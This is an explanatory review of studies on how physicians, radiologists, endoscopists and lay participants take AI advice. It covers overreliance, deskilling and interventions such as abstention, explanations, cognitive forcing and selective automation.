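*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports a pilot study in which general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw a fictitious AI's opinion and diagnosed the lesions again. When the AI was right about everyday cases, their accuracy rose from 73.6% to 86.8%, so they corrected about half of their mistakes. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 24 points. If they initially got 70% of those cases right, they gave up about a third of their correct diagnoses. Their confidence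 rose by 5.7 points even after wrong advice.

### Patients who contradicted the AI

Physicians may go on following an AI even when their own patients' outcomes contradict it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, analysed the responses of 223 physicians in two online experiments with an invented disease and an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

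| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "high sensitivity" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
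| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians should have treated every patient. The average physician withheld the drug from about ten more "low sensitivity" patients than "high sensitivity" ones, which would have meant about five fewer recoveries.

By following the labels, the physicians also created misleading evidence that the labels were correct. At these treatment rates, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients and 48% of "low sensitivity" patients in the first experiment would recover, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who looked only at each group's recovery rate would conclude that the AI was right.

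Even a careful physician could not have learned much about the labels from 60 patients. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so the recovery rates of these two groups could easily differ by up to 28 percentage points by chance. A physician who trusted the labels at the start could reasonably still believe in them at the end. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to an AI may be sensible when a disease is unfamiliar.

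The physicians' belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. That was enough evidence to rule out a 50-point increase in recovery, yet physicians rated the drug about that effective or better. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment because they often give it and patients often get better. This illusion can explain the mistake even if the physicians did not trust the AI.

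One result counts against the reputation mechanism. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI's classification as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely than the others did. However, the researchers had told the physicians nothing about the AI's record, so there was little reputation to respond to. The researchers also asked for the rating only after the last patient, and they suggest that such self-reports may miss attitudes people are unaware of.

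The physicians were also anonymous and reported their own profession. The disease was invented, so their medical knowledge could not help them, and every physician saw equally worthless labels. The experiments therefore show that physicians can persist with bad labels, but not whether they would have followed good ones more.

### Chess players whose AI got worse

If people judge an AI by its reputation, we would expect those who have come to rely on an accurate one to be slow to stop when it gets worse. In *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people to solve 30 chess puzzles with an AI's help. Participants chose a move on each puzzle before seeing the AI's. For one group, the AI was right on 80% of the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the last ten. For the other group, its accuracy rose from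 20% to 80%.

Of the five studies that Liu reanalyses, including this one, only the study of dermatologists tests professionals, so the participants here should not be taken for chess experts.

| Puzzles | AI's accuracy | Correct final moves in the group whose AI got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 32.8% |

Just after the change, these participants did about as well as if they had copied every move the AI suggested. Their own first moves had not become noticeably worse, so their performance fell because of how they responded to the AI's moves. It then partly recovered.

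Participants had enough evidence to notice the change in the AI's accuracy quickly. An AI with 20% accuracy is 64 times as likely as one with 80% accuracy to get exactly one of five puzzles right. But they had no reason to expect a sudden change, and might have attributed the first few mistakes to chance.

Liu calls the recovery partial adaptation. Of the 48 participants with a high enough score before the change, only four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of that score by the last five puzzles. This is a harsh standard, because the earlier score depended on a good AI. If participants could solve only a third of the puzzles alone, 32.8% would mean complete adaptation. Much of the original fall would then also come from losing the AI's help rather than from giving up right moves.

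### Pressure to agree

Physicians may also follow an AI because overriding it is risky for them. Bettelheim describes malpractice research in which mock jurors considered cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a CT scan. When an AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed it too. Jurors also blamed the radiologist less when they learned the AI's error rate.

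A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow up every AI warning. Dismissing a true warning can lead to a lawsuit like these, while acting on a false one usually means only an unnecessary test. This reason applies whether or not the radiologist finds the warning convincing, so it would increase both helpful and harmful switches. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that doctors will order more follow-up scans and exams to protect themselves.

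Fear of lawsuits does not explain every kind of uncritical acceptance. It can't easily explain why mammography readers missed cancers that the AI had also missed, because a radiologist who sees a tumour that the AI has not marked gains no legal protection by reporting it and no obvious legal advantage by keeping quiet. Mock jurors' verdicts also don't show how physicians behave, only what they have reason to fear.

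Physicians may also worry about blame outside the courtroom. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, who studies AI at Brunel University of London, suggests that experts could see agreeing with an AI as safer than having to defend a mistaken override.

### Finding fewer growths without the AI

Experts could also accept more wrong advice because they get worse at the task or stop paying attention. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that if AI rarely makes mistakes, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few it does make.

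The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, which they used on some days but not others. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

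Critics doubt that the AI was responsible. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre UK that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the endoscopists may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also thought three months was a very short time for such experienced clinicians to lose skill, and that they might just have changed their habits.

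The workload objection is weaker than it looks, because the endoscopists' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. According to Budzyń and colleagues, that number rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted these diagnostic colonoscopies but not the screening ones they replaced. But suspending screening could also have brought in different patients, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

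The colonoscopies done with AI after the change give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. If neither the patients nor the endoscopists had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had any AI. Fewer of the new patients may have had adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the endoscopists in those trials had become worse at working without it.

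The drop in detection also seems to have involved less serious growths. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062). They found cancers slightly more often, but cancers were too rare to compare the rates reliably.

A later review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, describes studies of deskilling as inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. In an exchange of letters about the Polish study, its researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

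In the same exchange, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot growths may practise that skill less and focus more on other parts of the examination. This becomes dangerous when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study measured only how endoscopists performed without AI, when they had no advice to accept, so the drop can't show that they had become more likely to follow wrong advice.

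If deskilling is real, however, uncritical acceptance would help hide it. Suppose the expert in the 100-case example switches to the AI's answer in 90% of disagreements, and years of relying on the AI have reduced the number of cases the expert would get right alone from 70 to 60. The expert's score with the AI falls by just one case, from 79 to 78. People probably wouldn't notice the lost skill until the AI failed or was unavailable.

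### Whether the same experts change over time

None of these studies followed the same experts from discounting an AI to accepting its advice uncritically, and no such study seems to exist. The American and Pakistani physicians differed in training, the model they used and how they got its advice. The American trial also planted no errors in the model's advice. Physicians who gained little from GPT-4's good answers might also have adopted some of its bad ones, in which case there was no change of behavior to explain.

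In the closest study to this, radiologists used an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, and by the second year the share of its positive results they rejected had fallen to 12%. This fall is consistent with the reputation mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists were still selective. If 120 of every 1,000 positive results were wrong, radiologists who rejected exactly those 120 would have a 12% rejection rate. Rejecting 12% of all positive results regardless of quality would give the same rate, but about 106 of the wrong results would be accepted.

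A good record does not always persuade experts to trust an AI. The radiologists who read chest X-rays knew the AI's record and still gave its advice little weight. The mammography readers first saw ten correct suggestions, which may have built their trust, but the study had no comparison group that didn't see them. In the personal finance experiment, self-described experts came to accept less of the AI's sound advice.

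## Attempts to make experts' use of AI advice more selective

Researchers have tried to improve how people use AI advice by withholding some of it, explaining it, or having people answer before they see it. These methods make people more selective only if they widen the gap between the helpful and harmful switch rates, not if they just raise or lower both.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

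Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task also know better when to trust it. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including these two.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, participants must have been very selective with the birds, making at least 65% of the helpful switches and at most 22% of the harmful ones. With the hotel reviews, they could have reached 69% by switching to the AI's answer in a random 78% of disagreements.

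### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI that abstains from advising on some decisions. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions. Each time, they chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. One group's AI advised on every decision. The other group read that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random, it displayed "No advice available". The researchers measured acceptance of the advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it.

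| Participants | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" were the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, not finance professionals. Abstention affected them and the other participants differently (p = 0.016), although the drop among the others was not significant on its own. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

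Wolczynski and colleagues argue that an AI that sometimes abstains spares confident people the effort of repeatedly comparing its advice with their own view. The self-described experts did report about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which the experts' acceptance of advice rose.

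Every question in the experiment had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them. Because it never gave bad advice, the experiment can't show whether acceptance of good and bad advice diverged. Among self-described experts, abstention multiplied the odds of accepting advice by about 2.6 when their first answer was wrong and by 1.6 when it was already good. That hints at better use of advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

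A real system would try to abstain when it was likely to be wrong, which could help even people who accept advice uncritically. In the earlier 100-case example, an expert who switches in 90% of disagreements gets 79 cases right. Suppose the AI abstains on 10 of the 14 cases where it would have contradicted a right answer, and on 4 of the 24 where it would have corrected a wrong one. The expert is no more selective than before, still following 90% of the advice, good or bad, but now gets 84 cases right because the AI has filtered out most of its bad advice.

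### Splitting and explaining the advice

Showing people how an AI reached its advice might help them spot its mistakes. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, showing separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications beside the overall verdict and adding written explanations. The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant saw one of four displays and judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable.

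| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| Split advice | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 |
| Split advice, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |

Participants followed right advice more often with the fullest display than with the plainest (77.4% vs. 67.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% vs. 43.8%). The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew by only about one percentage point, so they mostly agreed with the AI more. Nobody gave a judgment before seeing the advice, so these rates don't show how often it changed someone's mind.

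Accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the AI was correct on 75% of the cars. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was correct less than about 47% of the time, the fullest display would have made them less accurate than the plainest one.

When the two assessments agreed, the split display increased how often participants followed correct advice, from 70.8% to 80.0%, and incorrect advice, from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the assessments conflicted, the display made little difference to participants' behaviour. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability. That would help only if conflicts predicted errors, which they did not in this experiment.

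Explanations worked slightly better than splitting the advice. Averaged over both kinds of display, they raised the rate at which people followed right advice by 4.7 points and wrong advice by 2.3, but the difference between those increases was not significant. The highlighted words in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment also slightly widened the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice, again among lay people.

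An explanation may help only if it makes the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A Go engine meets that condition when it shows a professional how play would continue, because the professional can see on the board why a move fails. A written argument about a car's price gives a buyer much less to check.

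### Making people answer first

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts quick acceptance of advice, for example by making people wait for it or commit to an answer before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing designs with simple explanations among 199 lay participants. Forcing reduced their acceptance of wrong suggestions, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that it also reduced their reliance on correct ones. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more reluctant in general, though whether it also made them more selective depends on the size of each reduction.

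Forcing does not always reduce acceptance of AI recommendations either. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment on psychiatric decisions about violence risk in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The summary does not identify the 373 participants as clinicians. The methods did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

The most direct comparison among working professionals is the Milan mammography experiment, in which breast radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they made their own reading first as when they saw the advice first. However, answering first doesn't have to prevent helpful switches. Physicians also answered first in the workflow where GPT-4 compared its analysis with theirs, and their scores rose, but that trial did not separate the effect of answering first from the effect of the comparison.

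### Dividing cases between people and AI

*Selective automation* reduces the need for people to judge advice. A rule sends some cases to the AI alone, some to a person alone, and some to a person who also sees the AI's prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops such a rule for fact-checking and then tests it.

The rule starts from the AI's probability x that a statement is true. The probability must be calibrated, so that 80% of the statements rated 80% likely are in fact true. An AI that picks the likelier answer is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers also need V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. The AI should decide alone when

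max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide otherwise.

To measure V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 lay people in the United States to judge 30 statements each, using a probability from GPT-4o and, if they wished, web search. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), participants were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants would have done better by copying the AI. Under the rule, the AI therefore decides those cases and people decide the ones in between. The researchers then tested several policies on new participants to compare them.

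| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing whether a person or the AI should handle each case. This fits the radiology results, where uncertain predictions did more harm than good. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three earlier experiments that divided the work in advance, and the average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone was not statistically significant.

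Selective automation accepts every confident prediction, including the mistaken ones. It improves accuracy because people would have overridden too many of the correct ones, but it does not teach them to recognise wrong advice. It also depends on the AI's probabilities being well calibrated. The chest X-ray AI gave probabilities about twice as high as the true rate of abnormalities, so a hospital would have to correct them before using a rule like this.

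The gain from sending some cases to people shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would get 86.4% of cases right on its own. Under the best rule for choosing which cases to send to people, accuracy would be 86.7%, and people would receive only 13.9% of the cases. If people decided every case after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people still respond to a given probability as they did in 2024.

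Professionals may need different cut-offs from lay people. The lay fact-checkers underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists seemed to give the AI's evidence too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. This contrast is uncertain because the radiologists' apparent neglect of the AI nearly disappeared after recalibration.

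### Remedies tested on working professionals

The experiments on abstention, split advice and selective automation all used lay participants, but explanations have had some testing with professionals. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists diagnosed best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. They were at greater risk of following wrong suggestions when the model instead listed possible diagnoses, a format radiologists know well.

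In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the ChatGPT trial with planted errors, randomised 72 physicians with AI training to test a warning system. According to Clinical Trials Finder's copy of the registration, the system gives physicians a baseline figure for the model's accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial mainly tests whether this reduces acceptance of incorrect recommendations. Physicians' response to correct recommendations matters just as much, because the warnings could work by making them wary of all the model's advice. The confidence signal is the more promising part, because the endoscopists judged an AI's confidence well and relied on it heavily.

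Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested formats for AI advice on 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The physicians chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked through up to six difficult written cases, one of them without AI. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

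| Advice shown | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation did far better than the recommendations themselves. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid, a less directive format that the researchers had thought might encourage independent judgment. No format was significantly better than having no AI, but the single recommendation came close to significance (p = 0.077).

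The physicians were not clearly selective about adopting a recommendation in full. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Good and poor advice did differ in their effect on the choice of treatments one step away from the recommended one, such as slightly more or less fluid. The share choosing one of these neighbouring treatments fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor.

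Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians recognised weak recommendations and adapted them into better plans. That is plausible, but a general tendency to move toward the AI's advice could explain part of the pattern. Without AI, physicians usually chose treatments further from the poor recommendations, so moving partway would often have left them one step away. Treatments one step from a poor recommendation were also much more likely to be optimal than distant ones. A physician who moved partway toward every poor recommendation, without noticing that it was poor, would therefore often have ended up with a good treatment.
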